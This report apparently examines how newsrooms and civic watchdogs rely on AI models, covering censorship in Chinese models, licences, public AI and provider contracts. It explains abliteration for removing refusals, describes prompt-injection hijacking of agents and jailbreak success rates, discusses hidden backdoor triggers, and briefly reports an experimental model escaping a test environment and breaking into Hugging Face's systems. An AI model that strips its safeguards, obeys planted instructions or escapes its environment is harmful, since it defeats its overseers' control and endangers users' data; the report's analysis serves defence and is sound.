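| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 86% |

GLM-5.2 did better than OpenAI's model on the critical facts, so testing a model is more reliable than judging it by its developer's nationality. Moonshot blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. Kimi complied with only about a third of the rest, so the filter explains just part of its low score.

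A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A newsroom that tests a model only in English could therefore miss talking points that its Chinese-speaking readers will see.

### What remains after someone removes the refusals

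Most of these tests used hosted models, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the weights or from the host's filters. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) avoided this problem by running downloaded models on a single graphics card. One was a heavily compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is among the best models that fit on a large laptop.

Ko compared it with an "abliterated" copy, which somebody had edited to stop it refusing. To make such a copy, an editor records the model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, that the model uses when it refuses. The editor then changes the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction:

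new weights = W − r rᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights that feeds the model's internal state, and r has a length of one. The edit adds no new information, so a model that learned a false account of an event still has that account.

Ko gave each model 22 pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and asked whether each statement was true. The score was the probability of a yes to Taiwan's side minus the probability of a yes to Beijing's, so it ranged from −1 to +1. Abliteration removed every refusal about 1989 and raised Qwen's scores by 0.21 to 0.34. But the edited model still said that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, in English and in both forms of written Chinese. It also kept using Beijing's official names for the 1989 events.

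A four-sentence system prompt worked much better, raising the edited model's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. That is encouraging for toolmakers who know which subject is at risk, but a prompt about Taiwan won't correct an answer about Tibet. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, judges answers against Taiwan's constitution, a standard many people would dispute. The finding that refusals and opinions are separate doesn't depend on that standard.

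The same test found a slant in an American model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt gave a 91% probability that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic when Ko wrote the question in the simplified characters used in China, but 6% when he used the traditional characters of Taiwan. One possible explanation is that Chinese web pages in simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Fortune (2026) describes a study that found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a widely used training collection. The study also looked for signs of Chinese state media in Western models, and several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

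Further training can change a model more deeply than abliteration. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a project that trained DeepSeek-R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The new version refused fewer political questions and kept its ability to reason. But a developer who trains a model for an unrelated purpose may leave the slant in place. Colville and colleagues questioned a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen2.5. When they asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it once replied that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position.

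The evidence is mixed on whether distilled models inherit censorship. The American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the new model didn't inherit the censorship. However, CTGT sells distilled models, and it tested only one pair of models. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1's censorship could pass to a distilled model, though imperfectly. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, which may be why it inherited less political censorship.

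### Which civic work the slant affects

There is no obvious reason why a Chinese model would refuse a task or flatter anyone when reading a filing about power lines for a data centre in Virginia, transcribing council meetings, sorting letters about benefits or tracking hospital waiting times.

The lobbying monitor receives some filings from Chinese companies, and others on subjects such as arms sales to Taiwan. Its owners could find these with a keyword search and have a non-Chinese model summarise them. They could also repeat the cement-company swap on them. The swap matters more than counting refusals, because a summary that leaves out the word "Xinjiang" still looks complete.

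The slant affects the main work of groups that investigate forced labour or serve Chinese readers abroad. Organising tools have a wider problem, because the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' test refused almost a quarter of the requests set outside China. A tenants' association in Atlanta should try its actual requests on a Chinese model before choosing it.

### What the security tests found

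An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, a lobbyist could add a sentence to a filing instructing any AI reader to label the filing as routine. If the model can only write a label, the damage is one wrong label, but if it can also send email, a similar instruction might make it forward the group's contacts.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models from 2025 for this weakness. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of them, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result matters more for the monitor, because only its owners give it instructions.

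CAISI has a stake in the results. A presidential plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". Only one of the four American models in the comparison had downloadable weights. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) notes that the results apply to the versions tested, not to every Chinese model.

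CAISI's later work supports that warning. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones.

CAISI's published tests of Kimi are less useful for judging whether a civic tool can use it safely. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured what an attacker could do with the model. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results give governments a reason to worry about the release, but they don't show that Kimi would leak a newsroom's files.

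In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when some requests included irrelevant political details. R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time without such details, and 27% of the time when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested it might be a side effect of political training. The test covered a model from January 2025, and CrowdStrike sells protection against security flaws. Even the lower rate is high enough that a charity should have somebody review the code.

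### What inspection can rule out

Some US officials fear that Chinese developers have hidden backdoors in their models, though Albergotti reports that nobody has established this with solid evidence. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, then give worse answers. The weights alone can't send data anywhere, but the software that loads them might. TechRepublic describes a popular model-loading program with a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's computer. Running the model on a machine with no internet connection protects against such leaks, but not against bad answers.

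Researchers can inspect downloaded weights, which they can't do with a closed model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3, and linked both to alignment with the Chinese government. Inspection can't prove that no other such patterns exist, because researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model.

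Ordinary testing has a limit that the monitor's owners can calculate. If a model passes every one of n randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as:

3 ÷ n

This is the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the model made no mistakes on the 200 hand-labelled filings, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 300 of the 20,000 filings each quarter. After 10,000 perfect answers, the upper limit would be 0.03%, or six filings. But the formula only holds if the tests resemble the real work, and whoever planted a trigger would choose a phrase that testers are unlikely to use.

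The same uncertainty applies to American weights, and to closed models that outsiders can't inspect at all. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. The safest design for the monitor gives the model only the text of a filing and lets it return only a label, a summary and a quotation.

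### Licences and the next release

Chinese licences are mostly generous to small groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and Qwen under Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model if they keep the notice. The monitor's owners could have DeepSeek label 20,000 filings and then train a small model on the labels. They would need Anthropic's permission to do this with Claude.

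Some newer licences are more restrictive. GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, and Kimi K3 requires the largest users to display its name. MiniMax M3's acceptable-use policy could also restrict small groups. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms.

A generous licence covers only the models a company chooses to release. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its most capable model in 2025, only as a hosted service. In October, Lambert (2026) noted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that people in the industry were asking why nothing had followed the releases of Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. So far, companies have held back some models and added conditions to others, but the evidence does not show a general retreat from open weights.

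Chinese state policy has favoured open release. The 2021 five-year plan encouraged developers to publish their code, partly to speed up the country's own progress. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose improvements attract more users. The government also has reason to support open models because they spread China's influence abroad. But it approves AI services before their public launch and owns stakes in several of the companies, so it could reverse the policy quickly, and watchdogs abroad that rely on the models would have no say.

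### The American debate over a ban

The US government could also end access. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Trump administration officials revived earlier efforts to restrict Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

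Supporters of restrictions were worried about cybersecurity, since anyone can download a capable model and remove its safeguards. Opponents were worried about competition, and Axios warned that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that watchdogs most need alternatives to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nevertheless indicated that he didn't support a ban, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of open weights that Meta and Microsoft had signed, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it sells chips to people who run such models.

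The administration backed off for now. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed a middle course: requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before entering the market. That would treat developers more evenly, though a small developer might struggle to pay for the tests.

A ban on cloud companies offering Chinese models would affect small groups first, because most of them rent their computing. A group that kept the weights on its own machine could keep using them, unless the law also prohibited possession or use. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to local servers, or to a Chinese model improved by an American start-up and hosted by a European company. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce. Weak enforcement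 would not help a registered charity much, because its trustees and funders expect it to obey the law.

The Atlantic Council also gives an example of a use that a ban might prevent. According to preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face then investigated the break-in using a Chinese open-weight model running on its own computers.

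### How a saved model ages

The June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline could not have disabled a model stored on a newsroom's server. Alibaba can't raise the price of a saved copy of Qwen3.8 27B or change its answers. If the monitor's owners keep that copy, along with the software that runs it and a record of their tests, they can repeat this year's analysis in 2030 and get comparable results.

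However, the copy won't know about later events, such as a law passed in 2028, unless the owners supply the information. It will stay just as vulnerable to hijacking while attackers find better methods, and new computers may stop supporting the old software. The owners can retrain the model on recent filings, as Full Fact trained BERT on its own examples, but they can't make it match a new frontier model.

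A model's age matters little for sorting filings by subject, because accuracy that is good enough in 2026 will probably still be good enough in 2030. But the owners will need a newer model to detect disguised data-centre lobbying, because the lobbyists will also have newer models.

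## Can American, European or publicly funded open models take their place?

American and European open-weight models can already replace Chinese ones for sorting and summarising documents, though the best Chinese model still does better on harder work. Fully open and publicly funded models are easier to inspect but smaller and weaker. A group can keep any model it has downloaded, but it depends on a company, a funder or a government to release a better one.

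### What companies have released

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came out in June 2026, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and the start-up Reflection AI released Beam a day later. Lambert wrote that without those two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The French company Mistral had offered Mistral Large 4 only through an API but published the weights on 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon Ergo followed on 1 December.

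Amazon (2026) published a comparison of all five. The first two tests below cover professional work, and the third covers difficult command-line tasks.

| Model | Parameters | GDPval-AA | Briefcase-AA (Elo) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 86.2 | 1,615 | 46.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 86.7 | 1,347 | 30.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 86.3 | 1,281 | 5.1 |
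| Beam | 501 billion | 81.9 | 976 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 78.7 | 879 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 2.8 trillion | 89.0 | 1,672 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Not published | 90.8 | 1,797 | 65.2 |

The models perform almost equally on GDPval-AA, but Ergo also beat Claude Fable 5.2 on it, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong models. The Elo scores show a wider gap, with Ergo's work expected to win about 26% of comparisons with Opus 5.5's and Mistral's about 7%. The lobbying monitor's owners could probably sort filings with any of the top three Western models, but they would have more reason to try Ergo or Kimi on disguised filings.

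Amazon ran many of these tests itself. It also reports that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on private tasks drawn from Amazon's businesses, but outsiders can't repeat those tests. On Artificial Analysis's independent index, Kimi scores 47 and Ergo scores 38, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are older, dating from August 2025. The analyst Dylan Patel said OpenAI deliberately built them from publicly known components so that it could release something useful without giving away its techniques (Fortune, 2025). Any company that also sells closed models has the same reason to withhold some of its techniques.

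These models are cheap to rent. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written for Ergo. At that price, the lobbying monitor's yearly computing bill would be $128, compared with $640 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Muse Spark Open would cost $168 at its launch price. A newsroom with confidential files could instead run Muse Spark Open on two desktop Macs with 512 GB of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

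### What the licences allow

Beam has the simplest terms. Reflection released it under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as many Qwen models. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also published training recipes for adapting the model, along with tools for checking how the changes affect its safeguards.

Amazon, Meta and Mistral all put conditions on companies that sell access to their models. Amazon requires a separate contract once such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months, even if almost none of it comes from Ergo. A charity will not reach that limit, but it could have fewer hosts to choose from as a result. That has not happened so far with Muse Spark Open, which seven platforms offered on its first day.

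Meta's licence affects small groups more directly. Products built on the model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open" (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Lambert points out that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train on them. If the monitor's owners wanted a large model to label 20,000 filings and then train a small one on the labels, Beam would be the safer choice. Ergo's licence has no rule on training with outputs.

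Ergo's usage policy requires human oversight, testing and a notice to users when the model contributes to important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. A tenants' association advising on evictions would therefore face conditions similar to Anthropic's. Amazon also forbids removing the model's safeguards, but KIberblick found altered copies circulating a day after the release. Amazon can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, so these rules mostly affect groups that choose to follow them.

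European groups have another reason to consider Mistral. Customers who rent Ergo through Amazon's European data centres can't keep their requests in the EU, because Amazon may process them anywhere in the world. Mistral Large 4 handles all the EU's official languages, and Mistral trained it in its own European data centres, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

### Who pays for the computing

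Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors. Reflection used 10,500 newer ones for four weeks just for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. That is about seven million processor-hours, which would cost about $19 million at October's price for the older H100. Reflection's processors are more expensive.

Digital Watch's *Reflection secures SpaceXAI compute deal for open-source AI models* reports that Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to AIChief. Reflection's next model therefore depends partly on Elon Musk's SpaceX, even though Musk controls a competing chatbot, Grok. It also depends on Nvidia, which has invested $800 million in Reflection and made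 the chips that Reflection rents, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

American developers also rely on Chinese models. Thinking Machines, another American start-up, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last stage of training its open model Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A watchdog that chooses an American model to avoid Chinese political slant should still test it for that slant.

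The US government could also delay a release, but for now it has chosen not to. FutureSearch reports that the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta helped popularize open-weight language models by releasing Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Many developers, including those at mySociety, built on Llama.

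Meta then changed its strategy. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data had contained the answers to benchmark questions, and Meta reorganised its AI laboratories. *Life After Llama* reports that it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and recruited researchers with very large pay packages. In April 2026 it released the first Muse Spark as a closed model, with an API only for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions but made no commitment.

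Four months later Meta reversed course. On 10 August it released the small open model Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's. Meta kept its promise in October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. By then it already had Muse Spark 1.3, and a few days earlier it had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model.

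None of this disabled mySociety's copy of Llama. In April, Llama's users lost the prospect of a successor, and they had no say in either decision. They could have moved to a Chinese model while they waited, but they would have had to test it and repeat their training.

Meta's return doesn't make the supply of open models secure, because its reasons could change again. If Chinese developers stopped releasing strong open models, or Washington banned them, Zuckerberg's competitive argument would weaken. Amazon and Nvidia may have steadier motives, because both earn money when people run open models, Amazon by renting out computers and Nvidia by selling the chips inside them. Competition also helps, as when Ergo overtook Muse Spark Open 47 days after its release. Lambert had judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in October.

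### OLMo and Marin

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models and publishes their weights, data and code under permissive terms. Someone who suspects that OLMo plays down a company's lobbying can search its training data for text about that company, which isn't possible with Ergo or Kimi. OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 reported that the larger one performed nearly as well as Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model from earlier that year, after training on about a sixth as much text.

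Ai2 estimated that computing for the larger model cost about $2.75 million, excluding salaries. Reflection's monthly payment to SpaceX would cover that cost more than 50 times.

Marin, a project led by Stanford researchers, releases its models openly. Its members also propose and record experiments in public, including failed ones, so that outsiders can see why the developers made each choice. Its first model had 8 billion parameters.

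These projects are fully open but still depend on large companies. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million for Ai2's open models, and Nvidia promised $77 million in support. Marin has trained its models on Google's chips through a Google programme for researchers. If Nvidia or Google withdrew, Ai2 or Marin would be in a position like Full Fact's after it lost Google's funding. But anyone with the published data, the code and a few million dollars could continue from the last release.

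### Apertus and other public projects

Switzerland's Apertus is also fully open, but public institutions made it. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, which gave the model less to learn from. Commercial companies can't veto the next version, though the universities' budgets depend on the Swiss government.

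OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million to build open models for European languages. That would cover about nine days of Reflection's computing costs. Taiwan had spent more than $7 million by early 2024 on its own model to counter those from mainland China. Public projects of this size can serve languages that companies neglect, but they can't produce models that compete with frontier models.

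### A public option for AI

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in the Brookings Institution essay *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, proposed that the US government set up an agency to develop, maintain and run general-purpose models and offer them to everyone at a reasonable and reliable price. They based the idea on the federal agency that administers public health insurance. Private companies could still compete with the agency or work for it as contractors, but they would have to match its price, quality and ethical standards.

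The agency would decide which data to train on, how to reward good answers during training and whose interests to put first when trying to prevent harm. Sanders and colleagues would have it train on public-domain works, licensed content and data from people who consent, with political oversight and public participation in place of a company's private judgement.

*Public AI*, a 2025 white paper from Germany's Bertelsmann Stiftung, calls for public computing power, shared datasets and at least one fully open model close to the frontier in capability. It describes AI systems as more or less public depending on how openly people can use them, whether they serve public goals and how much control the public has, so a company's model running on a public computer would count as partly public.

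Sanders and colleagues suggested that the American agency would cost about as much as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. They called that sum a rounding error compared with the $50 billion Congress had approved for semiconductors.

The agency's annual budget looks smaller now. Reflection's computing alone costs $1.8 billion a year, and Beam trails the best Chinese models. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to AIChief, so the agency's budget would cover about 40 days of it. These contracts pay for serving customers as well as training, but the agency would have to serve customers too. It could afford a respectable model for transcription, sorting and summaries, but not one that could keep up with a company's best model in a contest.

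### Can a government's model check the government?

A publicly funded model would remove one conflict of interest but create another. The lobbying monitor's owners could use it to summarise OpenAI's filings without relying on OpenAI's own model, but they should be warier of using it to investigate the government department that runs it.

The political oversight that makes the model accountable to voters also gives a new administration a way to change its answers. The Trump administration has already pressed private companies to drop instructions about diversity, and it would need less pressure to change a model it owned. Sanders and colleagues recognize part of this danger, writing that essential technologies "cannot be uprooted and replanted every four to eight years", but they propose no specific protection, such as fixed terms for the agency's directors.

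Governments pay for some of their own critics. The GAO reports on federal failings, and Brazil's audit court examines public spending. But both have legal powers, permanent staff and a duty to publish, and an AI agency would need comparable independence. Using a private model does not fully protect against government interference either, since a government order shut down Claude Fable 5.

Publishing the weights would help more than promises of neutrality. If a later government slanted the model, watchdogs could compare the new version with the old one and keep using the old one. They could also use another country's model, such as Switzerland's Apertus when covering American politics. Using a model hosted by a government is riskier, because the government might see what reporters ask it. A newsroom investigating a ministry should keep its documents off that ministry's servers, even if the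 model is excellent.

### Training, hosting or adapting

A government could pay to host existing open weights for civic groups, or pay people to adapt them, without training a model itself. The table uses prices from this section and the earlier assumption that staff time costs $40 an hour.

| Use of $1 million | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| Training | About a third of the computing for OLMo 3's larger model |
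| Hosting | A year of Ergo for about 7,800 groups with the lobbying monitor's workload |
| Adapting | 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 people for a year |

Indirect evidence suggests that adapting and hosting open models does the most good. In SlashData's survey, developers using open models named computing costs and maintenance as obstacles more often than model quality. The German groups that monitor the far right mainly wanted better search and transcription, and few had anyone who knew how to set them up.

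Public bodies have also got results by adapting models that others trained, as Britain did with Consult and Brazil with ChatTCU. But mySociety had to rent its own server for OLMo 2, because a funder had paid for training and nobody provided hosting. When Apertus came out, a nonprofit called the Public AI Inference Utility addressed that problem by offering to run the model for the public.

Still, somebody has to train the models that others adapt. If public money went only to hosting and adapting models, civic groups would depend entirely on what Meta, Amazon or Moonshot decided next. Spending a few million dollars a year on a small, fully open model would keep the skills, data and code in public hands and leave most of a larger budget for the people who make the tools work.

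## Which laws, contracts and designs would reduce the dependence?

A small group can take the most useful measures without anyone's permission. It can keep its own test set, save its instructions, and have a second provider and a downloaded model ready. Standard contracts give customers little protection, and the existing schemes for verified users mostly serve security specialists and scientists. Laws that would let outsiders test a company's model, adapt it or buy access on fair terms are still proposals.

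### A tool that can switch models

The lobbying monitor's owners already have the most valuable part, their 200 hand-labelled filings. Like mySociety, they should make it easy to switch their program to another model, ideally by changing a single setting. They should also keep Qwen3.8 27B as a fallback and have a person check every flagged filing before publication, since a new model will make different mistakes from the old one.

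Mushkani proposes that public bodies store their prompts as plain text with version numbers and a change log, so that anyone can trace an answer to the exact wording used. The monitor's owners could then tell whether a change in their summaries came from a new instruction or a new model.

They would use these records often. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) estimates that businesses have to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. It also warns that a new model can look worse than it is if it gets instructions written for the old one. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the makers of one application, Tursio, dealt with this. Their instructions grew from a few lines to a page, and the work was significant even with a representative test set. The monitor's owners should adjust their instructions on half of the 200 filings and score the model on the other half, because scoring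 it on the filings used for the adjustments would inflate the result.

Switching models usually changes quality by a few points. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models by having one start a conversation and the other finish it. In conversations about a passage of text, the worst switch lowered the score by about 0.04, and one of the better ones raised it by as much. Switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference. The easiest replacement is therefore another model from the same provider, which helps when the provider retires a model but not when it closes the account.

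*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied with their rules under pressure. Moving an agent between Google's Gemma and either of two Chinese models changed the compliance rate by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. If the monitor's accuracy fell by 3.3 points, its owners would see six or seven extra mistakes in their 200 test filings, which they might attribute to chance. The same drop would cause 660 extra mistakes in a quarter's 20,000 filings.

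### Two providers and one government

Suppose each of two providers is unavailable for 18 days a year, about as long as Claude Fable 5 was offline in June. If their outages have nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap is:

days both are down = 18 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.9

A group that can switch between them would lose about 21 hours a year instead of 18 days. But the sum depends on the outages being independent. If the same cause stops both providers for s days a year, the overlap becomes roughly:

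days both are down = s + (18 − s)² ÷ 365

| Days a year with a shared cause | Days both are down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9.2 |
| 18 | 18 |

If only a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, the group loses almost three times as much service as it would if the two providers failed independently. If a single government order shuts down both providers for all 18 days, having a second provider doesn't reduce the loss.

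The June order named one company, but the US government also influences access to other companies' models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported in July, citing a CNBC source, that a programme called Gold Eagle would let the White House approve which companies could use new models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, an executive order in June also planned a voluntary scheme to show the government certain models before anyone else. The threshold for coverage is classified, so customers can't easily tell whether the same restriction would apply to both their providers. Providers can also share a commercial weakness. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that several applications offer little real choice if they all depend on the same cloud, chips or model.

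A downloaded model on the group's own machine restores most of the gain, because it fails for different reasons, such as a broken graphics card. If that machine were also down for 18 days a year, an 18-day order covering both providers would leave the group without any model for about 0.9 days on average. During the order, the owners would have to accept weaker results on disguised filings. Keeping a hosted backup ready by running the 200 test filings through it each quarter would cost about $1.60, even at Gemini 4 Carbon's price.

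### What API contracts promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract when nobody is at fault | 30 days' notice | By not renewing, with 30 days' notice |
| Price rises | 30 days after posting, or sooner if it notifies the customer | 14 days after posting |
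| Main reasons for suspension | Breach, security risk, legal bar, materially higher costs, loss of a supplier | Breach, security emergency, legal requirement |
| Warning of a suspension | Reasonable efforts to give notice, with no deadline | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand, unless it needs to act at once |
| Liability | None for a suspension; otherwise usually capped at 12 months' fees | Usually capped at 12 months' fees |
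| Fixed model version | No promise | No promise, but notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do |

Anthropic has an unusually broad right to suspend a service that has become materially more expensive to provide, although nothing suggests that it has used this right against a watchdog. It can also suspend a service that the law prohibits, which would cover another order like the one in June, and no ordinary contract could protect a customer from such an order.

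Anthropic and OpenAI must both describe a breach and allow 30 days to fix it before they end a contract because of it. But they can suspend the customer in the meantime, and neither contract requires them to explain a suspension in the same detail. A customer who disagrees must try to settle the matter informally, for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 with OpenAI, before going to arbitration. A fact-checker suspended at the start of an election campaign could still be suspended when the campaign ends. A group that spends $640 a year could usually claim no more than that in damages.

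Appeals to the company may be faster but seem to rarely succeed. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a developer's blog post, reports that about 3.3% of appeals succeeded and that only 0.12% of banned accounts were restored on appeal. Those figures imply that fewer than 4% of banned users had an appeal decided. Many of the bans may have been justified, so the figures don't show how a watchdog would fare.

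Groups that build inside ChatGPT have even less security. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, allow the company to remove a custom version of ChatGPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. The company also doesn't promise that test features will remain available. A charity that wants a public chatbot to last should build it on the API and avoid models labelled as previews.

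Large customers can negotiate contract terms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends that public bodies use their buying power to demand exportable records, access for audits, and plans for continuity and exit. Brazil's audit court could ask for these terms, and small newsrooms might be able to if they buy through an association. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also asks companies for stable model versions and a fast-track appeal for researchers.

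Providers can object that old versions occupy expensive chips and that a warning gives an attacker time to do damage. A published end date for each version would limit how long it occupies those chips. OpenAI's contract already addresses the second objection by letting the company skip the warning when it has to, and a customer could still get reasons and a quick review afterwards.

### Verified users

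A verified-access scheme lets approved people do things that a model's safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers: Defense Access for work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access for authorised break-in tests, and Specialized Access for tests of critical systems such as power grids. All three include the restricted Mythos models.

Nonprofits with a suitable account can apply for any tier, but individuals can get only Defense Access. An individual must pass the identity check, have a paid plan and describe the work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no deadline. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. According to the October version of Anthropic's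 *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel access. That could count against even an honest watchdog in an authoritarian country.

A newsroom's security specialist could therefore get Mythos fairly quickly to protect the newsroom's own systems. A charity that examines activists' phones for spyware would probably need a second approval, because the basic grant doesn't cover work for clients. Neither grant would let anyone probe a benefits agency's website without the agency's permission, since the usage policy still applies.

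OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), OpenAI will also give 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four colleagues from the same institution. That programme is for scientific and mathematical research, so getting in might be hard for a political scientist and would almost certainly be hard for a lobbying monitor.

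No comparable scheme appears to exist for journalists, auditors and civic groups. A small precedent exists in Europe, where Anthropic must make media, fact-checkers and civil society groups eligible to use its watermark detector. A wider scheme could authorise such groups to run bias tests that involve jailbreaks, analyse officials' public contacts, or train a small model on a large one's labels. None of these activities requires help with hacking or biology, so the provider could leave its strongest safeguards in place.

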